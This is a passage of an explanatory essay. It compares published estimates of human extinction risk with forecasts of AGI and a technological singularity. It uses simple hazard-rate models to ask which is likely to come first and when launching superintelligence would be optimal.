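Most of these events would be more dangerous together than separately. A country that had just fought a nuclear war might be unable to deflect an asteroid or develop a vaccine. *Extinction of the human species* notes that some of the worst mass extinctions probably had several causes that intensified each other. For example, the asteroid linked to the dinosaurs' extinction struck while enormous lava flows were already damaging the environment. Even so, ÓhÉigeartaigh considers total extinction "a very high bar" for several disasters at once.

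The natural limit of 1 in 87,000 a year gives a rough idea of the risk survivors would face after a collapse. If civilization took 1,000 years to recover and the survivors were as exposed to natural dangers as early humans, the chance that those dangers would wipe them out in that time would be about 1%. Humans lived in small, scattered groups for most of their history, so losing modern technology need not mean extinction. The estimate would be too low if the disaster had ruined the soil or left a disease behind.

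### What people have estimated

The first widely quoted survey was very informal. Sandberg and Bostrom (2008), in *Global Catastrophic Risks Survey*, asked participants at an Oxford conference on such risks for their best guesses about disasters before 2100. The median chance of human extinction was 19%. Wikipedia's *Global catastrophic risk* lists the medians for separate causes:

- 5% for weapons made with molecular nanotechnology, and another 0.5% for a nanotechnology accident
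- 5% for superintelligent AI
- 4% for all wars, with nuclear war at 1%
- 2% for an engineered pandemic, and 0.05% for a natural one

The organizers advised taking the results "with a grain of salt". People who attend a conference on catastrophes probably worry about them more than most people do. The survey also left out climate change. The high figure for nanotechnology reflects fears at the time about machines that have not appeared.

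In his 2020 book *The Precipice*, Ord put the chance of an existential catastrophe in the next hundred years at 1 in 6. He put the risk from AI at 1 in 10, from engineered pandemics at 1 in 30, from nuclear war and climate change at 1 in 1,000 each, and from all natural causes together at about 1 in 10,000. Much of the remaining risk comes from technologies nobody has foreseen. These figures are one person's judgement after years of study.

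Ord's one in six is his estimate of the chance of an existential catastrophe, which need not kill everyone, so his chance of extinction must be lower. Writers often quote the figure as the chance of extinction, as *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) and Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* do.

If AI and the other dangers are independent, the chance of avoiding all the others is (1 − 1/6)/(1 − 1/10), or about 92.6%. That leaves a 7.4% chance of a catastrophe from something other than AI, or about 1 in 1,300 a year. Ord meant his figures to give only the right order of magnitude, and Thorstad thinks those for climate change and engineered pandemics are too high. ÓhÉigeartaigh also cites an earlier paper, co-written by Snyder-Beattie, that calls extinction from an engineered disease extremely unlikely, though not impossible.

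The 2022 tournament was much more careful. Its 169 participants, 89 superforecasters and 80 experts, made forecasts alone, then argued about them in teams for months and revised them. Nobody can check a forecast for 2100 in time to reward the forecaster, so the organizers rewarded participants for predicting what the others would say. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* gives a median chance of extinction by 2100, from all causes together, of 1% among superforecasters and 6% among experts. For AI alone, the superforecasters' median was 0.38% and the AI experts' was 3%.

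In March 2026, users of Metaculus, a website where anyone can make forecasts, gave a mean chance of 5% that humanity would be extinct or nearly so by 2100, according to *The Economics of p(doom)*. About three percentage points of that came from AI, leaving about two for all other causes.

To compare these estimates, convert a probability *P* over *n* years into a constant yearly rate:

$$h = 1-(1-P)^{1/n}$$

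Each row below leaves out AI. For the survey and the tournament, the rate comes from adding up the medians for the causes named.

| Estimate | What it covers | Yearly rate, roughly |
|---|---|---|
| Oxford conference, 2008 | Extinction from nanotechnology, war and disease | 1 in 800 |
| Ord, 2020 | Existential catastrophe from all causes but AI | 1 in 1,300 |
| Metaculus, March 2026 | Extinction or near-extinction from all causes but AI | 1 in 3,700 |
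| Tournament experts, 2022 | Extinction from nuclear war and disease | 1 in 5,000 |
| Tournament superforecasters, 2022 | Extinction from nuclear war, disease and natural disasters | 1 in 86,000 |

The highest rate is about a hundred times the lowest. Different definitions explain some of the gap, but the two tournament rows use the same definition and still differ by a factor of 17.

### Why you can't subtract the medians

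It is tempting to get the superforecasters' risk from everything but AI by taking 0.38% from 1%, which leaves 0.62%. Adding their medians for nuclear war, disease and natural disasters gives only 0.09%. Neither sum is reliable, as an example with three imaginary forecasters shows:

| Forecaster | AI | Everything else | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0% | 1% | 1% |
| Second | 1% | 0% | 1% |
| Third | 5% | 5% | 10% |
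| Median | 1% | 1% | 1% |

The median forecaster gives causes other than AI a 1% chance of driving humans extinct. Subtracting the median forecast for AI from the median for all causes would wrongly suggest that the group sees no danger except AI, because the median forecaster on one question may not be the median forecaster on another.

The tournament asked about total risk separately, so a participant's total didn't have to match the sum of their estimates for individual causes. The experts' 3% for AI came from 29 AI specialists, while the 6% for all causes came from experts in several fields. For the superforecasters, the gap between 0.09% and 0.62% could include dangers the organizers didn't ask about, such as unknown technologies, but some of it may come from the statistics alone.

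### Why the two groups never agreed

The organizers offered money for persuasive arguments, but after four months hardly anyone had changed their mind. In *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) think participants looked for evidence that supported what they already believed, which is easier when forecasts can't be proved wrong for decades. The people most worried about AI made extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the next few years, and they overestimated how worried everyone else was.

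Some participants gave more ordinary explanations in comments on the institute's announcement. They said they had to argue through written notes, often hasty, and that replies could take more than a week. One commenter pointed out that 51% of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters, so those who stayed may have been unusually open to strange ideas. About 42% of the experts, compared with 9% of the superforecasters, had also attended a meeting of the effective altruism movement, which has long worked on extinction risk.

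How you ask the question may matter even more. In a related survey of the public, people who answered in odds (such as "1 in 1,000") gave estimates about a million times lower than people who answered in percentages. An employee of the institute thought this probably affected the tournament's participants less, since they were more used to probabilities. But nobody has tested that, and even an effect a thousandth as large would be enough to change the result.

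By 2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers. In *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*, the institute reports that the two groups had been about equally accurate. Both had underestimated progress in AI, the superforecasters by more than the experts. The superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance, and the experts 8.6%, that an AI system would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. This happened in July 2025.

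This is a reason to trust the superforecasters less about AI, but not about nuclear war or disease. Across the whole tournament, participants' accuracy on the short-term questions had almost no correlation with their views on extinction, so accuracy about the next three years doesn't seem to help us judge who is right about the next eighty.

### Is killing everyone as hard as it looks?

Some people think extinction is very unlikely because even extreme disasters would leave many people alive. If three disasters in a row each killed 99% of the people alive at the time, about 8,000 of today's eight billion would remain, which is too many to count as extinction in the tournament. The survivors would also be the people best placed to survive the next disaster, because of where they lived, what they could grow or what they were immune to. This is a good argument that nuclear war and climate change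 wouldn't cause extinction, since neither would involve hunting down remote survivors.

The argument is weaker for a threat that spreads by itself or a weapon designed to kill everyone. It also assumes that the later deaths are as hard to cause as the earlier ones, but a small group of survivors might die out because it couldn't feed itself or have enough children.

Those who distrust the past as a guide add that nobody in 1900 could have listed nuclear weapons among the dangers of the coming century. Even the superforecasters expected the risk of nuclear extinction to rise. Their median estimates were 0.001% by 2030, 0.01% by 2050 and 0.074% by 2100, which imply a yearly risk after 2050 about ten times that of the 2020s. *Extinction of the human species* suggests that technologies not yet developed may be the greatest direct danger.

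That is plausible, but it can't justify a particular number. There is no evidence about technologies nobody has thought of, so we can't rule out either Ord's 1 in 30 for unforeseen dangers or a figure a hundred times smaller. How fast such dangers appear also depends on how fast technology advances, so a constant yearly rate could be far too high for a century of stagnation and far too low for one of rapid invention.

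## Which is likely to come first

A singularity will probably come before extinction if it is possible and follows within a few decades of the AI systems that forecasters now expect. Extinction would be more likely to come first only if the yearly risk from wars, plagues and other disasters were very high, or the wait for a singularity were very long.

### A race between two rates

Let *e* be the hazard rate of extinction and *s* the hazard rate of a singularity, and suppose for now that both stay constant. The chance that neither has happened after *t* years is exp[−(*e* + *s*)*t*]. To find the chance that extinction comes first, add up the chance of extinction at every future moment that neither event has yet preceded:

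$$P(\text{extinction first})=\int_0^\infty e\,\exp[-(e+s)t]\,dt=\frac{e}{e+s}$$

The length of the wait drops out, and only the ratio of the two rates matters.

| Extinction rate *e* | Singularity rate *s* | Even chance of a singularity within | Extinction comes first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% a year | 2% a year | 35 years | 0.5% |
| 0.07% a year | 2% a year | 35 years | 3.4% |
| 0.07% a year | 0.2% a year | 350 years | 26% |

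The higher extinction rate is close to Ord's estimate for all causes except AI, though his estimate also includes catastrophes that leave survivors. The lower rate falls between the rates implied by the tournament's experts and its superforecasters.

When *s* is much larger than *e*, the answer is close to *e*/*s*, so a tenfold error in either rate produces nearly a tenfold error in the result. Errors that large are likely, since estimates of *e* alone differ by a factor of about a hundred. *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* explains why such forecasts are weak. An insurer can estimate a driver's chance of an accident by counting accidents among similar drivers, but there are no similar past events to count for extinction by AI. The same is true of a singularity. The formula can still show which beliefs lead to which answers.

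### If a singularity is impossible

Suppose there is a probability *q* that no singularity can ever happen, perhaps because AI research gets harder faster than AI can speed it up. Extinction then wins by default, as long as its hazard rate stays constant. Over all time,

$$P(\text{extinction first})=q+(1-q)\frac{e}{e+s}$$

For the chance that extinction comes first within the next *T* years, each part needs a time limit:

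$$q\left[1-\exp(-eT)\right]+(1-q)\frac{e}{e+s}\left[1-\exp(-(e+s)T)\right]$$

The table uses a 20% chance that a singularity is impossible, and takes 2100 to be 74 years away.

| *e* | *s* | Extinction first, over all time | Extinction first, by 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 2% | 20% | 0.5% |
| 0.07% | 2% | 23% | 3.1% |
| 0.07% | 0.2% | 41% | 4.8% |

Allowing for the possibility that a singularity can't happen adds 15 to 20 percentage points to each all-time figure, but less than half a point to each figure for this century. If *e* is 0.07%, even someone certain that a singularity is impossible should put the chance of extinction by 2100 at only about 5%.

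A sceptic who says extinction will come first might therefore mean that humanity will die out within a few generations, or only that it will die out eventually. If only natural dangers remained, with a 1 in 87,000 chance of extinction each year, the average wait would be 87,000 years. The risk is unlikely to stay constant for that long. If defences or settlements beyond the Earth lowered it fast enough, humanity might never face either event.

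### What the timeline forecasts imply

Most forecasts give dates for artificial general intelligence (AGI), broadly AI that can do nearly all mental work as well as people. AGI might come long before a singularity, or never lead to one.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a survey from April and May 2026. The survey defined AGI strictly, as a commercially available system that outperforms nine in ten professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful mental tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system existed. If that happens, the experts expect it by 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and 75% by 2065. The superforecasters' median date was 2047.

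Multiplying the experts' dates by their 80% gives an overall chance for each year, and from that a yearly rate:

| By | Chance of AGI | Yearly rate since the previous date |
|---|---|---|
| 2039 | 20% | 1.7% |
| 2050 | 40% | 2.6% |
| 2065 | 60% | 2.7% |
| 2100 | 80% | 2.0% |

The figures are rough because they combine medians from different questions. But they stay close enough to 2% that the constant rate in the race is a fair summary of what this panel expects for AGI.

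Other forecasters expect it sooner. Longterm Wiki, which copies questions from Metaculus, shows a median forecast of August 2032 for the first general AI system, based on about 1,800 forecasters. An even chance within six years is equivalent to a constant chance of about 11% a year. If a singularity came as soon as the first general AI system did, the chance of extinction coming first at *e* = 0.07% would fall to about 0.6%.

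In *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (2026), the AI Futures project, which wrote the 2025 scenario *AI 2027*, expects an earlier milestone within a few years. This is the "Automated Coder", an AI so good at programming that the leading AI company would rather fire its human programmers than stop using it. The project estimates that AI has advanced at 70–90% of the speed in its scenario. At 75% of that speed, the Automated Coder would arrive in mid-2027.

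In one of their methods, a forecaster named Daniel assumes that AI makes programmers about twice as fast today and guesses that the milestone corresponds to 20 times as fast. The gain above normal speed therefore has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.2 doublings. At five months each, that is 21 months, or about May 2028. If programmers were only 4% faster today, which Daniel considers roughly a lower bound, the same calculation would give spring 2030. All these forecasts assume that progress goes as fast as is technically feasible, with no government slowing it down. If anyone does slow it down, the milestone will come later than forecast.

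### The gap between AGI and a singularity

When *e* is small and constant, the chance that extinction comes first is roughly *e* multiplied by the average wait for a singularity. If a singularity came 20 years after AGI, the delay would add about 1.4 percentage points to that chance at *e* = 0.07% a year. The increase is small because 20 years is short compared with the roughly 1,400 years humanity would last on average at that rate.

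The average wait for a singularity can be much longer than the median. Suppose a singularity is equally likely to come in 10 years or in 1,000. At the same extinction rate, extinction comes first about a quarter of the time, nearly always in the 1,000-year case. Someone who is fairly sure of AGI in the 2030s can therefore still think extinction has a sizeable chance of coming first, if they also think a singularity might take many centuries to follow.

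The best evidence on this gap comes from a 2023 Forecasting Research Institute study that brought together 11 people worried about AI and 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters. Both groups strongly expected AI to exceed human performance in more than 95% of economically relevant fields by 2100, with median probabilities of 88% and 90%. They disagreed far more about when AI would displace humans as the main force shaping what happens in the world. The worried group's median date was 2045, and the sceptics' was 2450.

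That displacement is closer to a singularity than AGI is, though it isn't the same thing because it could happen gradually. The sceptics' date implies a rate of about 0.16% a year. Combined with *e* = 0.07%, that would give extinction a 30% chance of coming first. But superforecasters also tend to think extinction is unlikely. With the tournament superforecasters' rate of 1 in 86,000 a year for war, disease and natural disasters, the chance falls to 0.7%. Subtracting their AI forecast from their total gives a higher extinction rate, but the chance is still only about 5%.

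The 26% in the first table therefore combines AI sceptics' expectation of a late singularity with the high risk from other causes expected by people worried about catastrophes. Someone could consistently hold both views, but few of the forecasters in these studies seem to.

### Asking the question directly

Forecasters have given very few direct estimates of whether an existential catastrophe will come before AGI. In response to a set of questions posted online in 2020, one participant who explained their answers put the chance at 1%. This is one person's opinion, and it concerns AGI rather than a singularity.

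A related Metaculus question, *Will we reach 2050 without the development of artificial general intelligence* (2024), also requires that there be no major global conflict. In October 2025 its 99 forecasters gave a 5% chance of reaching 2050 with neither, which implies a 95% chance of AGI, a major conflict, or both. The forecast doesn't show which would come first, and nearly everyone could survive a major conflict.

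Forecasts by cause are more informative. *Forecasting thread existential risk* (2020) reports that Metaculus users in 2019 gave a 9.2% chance that some disaster would kill more than 95% of humanity by 2100. AI accounted for 7.3 percentage points of that, or about 79% of the risk. In *Ragnarök Question Series*, Tamay asked the site's users about global catastrophes in general, and they gave AI only a 35% chance of being the cause if one happened. AI's share seems to rise with the severity of the disaster. On these figures, many catastrophes that might come before a singularity would leave people alive to reach one later.

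### A collapse may only delay a singularity

The race so far leaves out recoverable collapses. Suppose that civilization collapses at a rate *c*, that a fraction *d* of collapses end in extinction, and that the world fully recovers from the rest. If no singularity can happen during a collapse, the chance of extinction coming first becomes

$$\frac{e+cd}{e+cd+s}$$

If humanity recovers from a collapse, the yearly chances of extinction and a singularity are the same as before, so only collapses that kill everyone change the odds of which comes first. If the yearly chance is *e* = 0.07% for extinction from other causes and *s* = 2% for a singularity, and a collapse happens every 500 years on average, the chance that extinction comes first rises from 3.4% to 3.5% when one collapse in 100 kills everyone. It rises to 5.2% when one in five does.

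The delay still makes a singularity this century less likely. It could also be permanent, if the survivors lacked the fuel or metals to rebuild a computer industry. Those cases count as futures in which a singularity is impossible.

### The dangers may grow as AI does

Assuming a constant extinction rate also ignores the possibility that AI makes other dangers worse. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) warn that AI systems skilled at hacking and virology could make it easier for rogue actors to cause catastrophes, and that AI could upset the balance of power and raise the odds of war between great powers. They propose a form of deterrence in which a state that tries to dominate the world through AI can expect its rivals to sabotage the attempt. Successful deterrence might slow down a singularity as well as prevent a war, though the sabotage might itself start a war if deterrence failed.

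The evidence on whether AI helps people make weapons is limited. A randomised trial published in 2026 tested whether AI models from mid-2025 helped novices with laboratory work in biology. Novices with AI were not clearly better at completing the whole procedure than those without it, though the models showed signs of helping modestly with some steps. This is reassuring about untrained people using those models, but it is weaker evidence about trained biologists or the much more capable models that companies have released since.

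If AI progress doubled the rates of both extinction and singularity, the odds of each coming first would stay the same, and the first event would come sooner. The odds shift toward extinction only if AI raises the extinction rate by a larger factor. Suppose that the last ten years before a singularity are unusually dangerous, with a 1% chance of extinction each year from AI-assisted weapons and wars over AI. Humanity would then have a 9.6% chance of dying out in that decade, whether it began in 2030 or 2130. An earlier singularity would therefore shorten the wait without reducing this risk.

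### Extinction by AI without an explosion

AI could also kill everyone without a singularity. Let *a* be the hazard rate of such an extinction. The formula becomes

$$\frac{e+a}{e+a+s}$$

Nobody has measured *a*, and the surveys don't separate it from extinction by a runaway AI. The AI experts in the 2022 tournament gave a 3% chance of extinction by AI by 2100. If a third of that risk came without a singularity, it would add one percentage point. By comparison, the tournament's experts gave nuclear war and disease together roughly 1.6 points.

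For people who fear AI most, extinction by AI without runaway technological change could be the largest part of the risk. The worried group in the Forecasting Research Institute's 2023 study put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20%, and the sceptics put it at 0.12%. If a quarter of the worried group's figure represented this kind of extinction, that would be 5%, more than any of the by-2100 figures above. On their view, whether a slow but superhuman machine counts as a singularity therefore matters more than the combined risk from nuclear war, disease and asteroids.

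Metaculus users seem to expect that if AI causes human extinction, it will most likely do so some time after AGI arrives. Metaculus' *If humanity goes extinct due to an AI catastrophe before 2300* (2022) had a median extinction date of February 2046. In another Metaculus question, *Five years after AGI, will humans be extinct?* (will_aldred, 2024), 142 forecasters put the chance at 2%. These forecasts suggest that AGI would usually come before extinction, but AI could still kill everyone before any singularity.

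### State risks and step risks

Whether a later singularity is safer depends on the distinction between state risks and step risks, which comes from Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*. According to the EA Forum's *State vs. step risk*, a state risk comes from being in a certain condition and grows with the time spent in it. For example, an asteroid is more likely to hit the Earth by 2030 than by 2029. A step risk comes from moving to a new condition and doesn't generally grow with the time the move takes. AI is perhaps the clearest example of a step risk.

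Delaying a singularity increases humanity's exposure to state risks, but it may reduce the step risk if people use the time to make AI safer. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* works out how long to wait. Let *R* be the chance that launching a superintelligent system ends in catastrophe, and suppose that a successful launch removes the other dangers. The chance of a good outcome from launching after *t* years is

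$$\exp(-et)\,(1-R)$$

The first factor is the chance of surviving the wait, and the second is the chance of surviving the launch. Waiting helps as long as 1 − *R* is growing by a larger percentage each year than the background extinction rate *e*. If safety research reduces *R* by a constant proportion *k* each year, the best time to launch is when

$$R=\frac{e}{e+k}$$

If the background rate is 0.1% a year and the launch risk falls by 10% a year, humanity should wait until the launch risk is about 1%. That takes 30 years if the risk starts at 20%.

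| | Launch now | Launch after 30 years |
|---|---|---|
| Extinction from something else first | 0% | 3% |
| Catastrophe at launch | 20% | 1% |
| Good outcome | 80% | 96% |

Waiting makes the future much safer overall, although it raises the chance that extinction comes before a singularity. Someone who cared only about reaching a singularity before extinction would launch immediately and accept a 20% chance of catastrophe.

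The gain from delay depends on safety work succeeding. If the launch risk fell by only 0.5% a year, the best delay would be about 36 years, but it would raise the chance of a good outcome by less than half a percentage point.

The model also shows why rivals might launch too early. By the same formula, a government that puts its own yearly risk of destruction at 1% should accept a launch risk of up to 9%. If researchers published a technique that cut the launch risk from 20% to 5%, that government would launch, although humanity as a whole would do better to wait until it fell to 1%. Sharing a safety technique could therefore bring forward a launch that is still too dangerous.

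### The case against a long delay

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) argues for moving quickly towards AGI and then pausing briefly before full deployment, which he calls "swift to harbor, slow to berth". He compares developing superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal disease, because about 170,000 people die every day and a superintelligent AI might cure ageing.

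He assumes that people alive today have 40 years left on average, and that a successful superintelligence would extend this to 1,400. Launching immediately then raises life expectancy if

$$(1-x)\times1400>40$$

where *x* is the chance that it kills everyone. The inequality holds for any *x* below about 97%. This compares launching now only with never launching. When Bostrom lets people wait for safer systems, his models usually recommend a delay of months or a few years, unless the risk starts very high and safety work is slow. He expects the fastest progress on safety to come soon after AGI exists, because researchers can then test the actual system. That is why he prefers a pause at the end to slow progress before it.

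His delays are shorter than the 30 years above mainly because he counts each person's death during the wait as a harm of waiting. A life expectancy of 40 years implies a death rate of about 2.5% a year. Using that rate in the simple formula raises the acceptable launch risk from 1% to 20%. But these deaths don't make extinction more likely, since people have children. He asks whether delay is good for people alive today and deliberately leaves out the interests of future generations. If their existence matters, the acceptable risk is much lower.

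Bostrom also lists ways a pause could go wrong. Countries might cheat in secret, or go to war over suspected cheating. Work might move to the military or to less careful developers. Computers and algorithms might keep improving in the meantime, so that AI would advance more suddenly once the pause ended. These are strong objections to a badly enforced pause, which could raise both the state risk and the step risk.

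In *Full speed ahead*, the mathematician Olle Haggstrom calls the accelerationism he sees in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* abhorrent in present circumstances. A critic in the online discussion of the paper worried that people would quote its calculations in favour of acceleration, even though it disclaims any policy recommendation. The reply was that the interests of existing people may be one part of a more complete moral view and are worth analysing separately. That is reasonable, but an analysis of only those interests can't show that the 97% risk is acceptable for humanity.

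### The case for slowing down

*How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) evaluates delaying superintelligent AI by comparing the risk it poses with the total risk from all sources. If AI accounts for most of the total, a delay can easily reduce the overall risk. If the extinction risk while waiting is 0.07% a year, a ten-year delay adds about a 0.7% chance of extinction. Someone who puts the risk from launching AI now at 20% should accept the delay if it lowers that risk to about 19.4%.

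People who think AI is fairly safe have less to gain from delaying it, but they often think the other dangers are small too. If the launch risk were 0.12%, the sceptics' figure for AI catastrophe by 2100, a ten-year delay with a 0.7% chance of extinction from other causes would add more risk than it could remove. At the superforecasters' rate of 1 in 86,000 a year, however, the same delay would carry only about a 0.012% chance of extinction, and reducing the launch risk by a tenth would roughly offset that.

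Several people called for slower AI progress in 2026, but they wanted very different things. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares had already proposed a global ban on advanced AI in a 2025 book, which Bostrom's paper answers. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published in September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei called for outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordination within the industry and cooperation between countries. Haggstrom had counted him among the accelerationists earlier that year. Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed that companies needed to pace the frontier, according to the news agency ANI. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta suggested an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary, ETV Bharat reported, and President Trump said the United States would not be "putting on brakes", according to the Associated Press.

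The strongest argument against waiting, that it prolongs exposure to other causes of extinction, hardly applies to short pauses. In August 2026 Axios reported that OpenAI had paused one kind of training for two weeks. Even if the pause had delayed a singularity by the full two weeks, the added risk of extinction, at a risk of 0.07% a year, would have been about 1 in 37,000.
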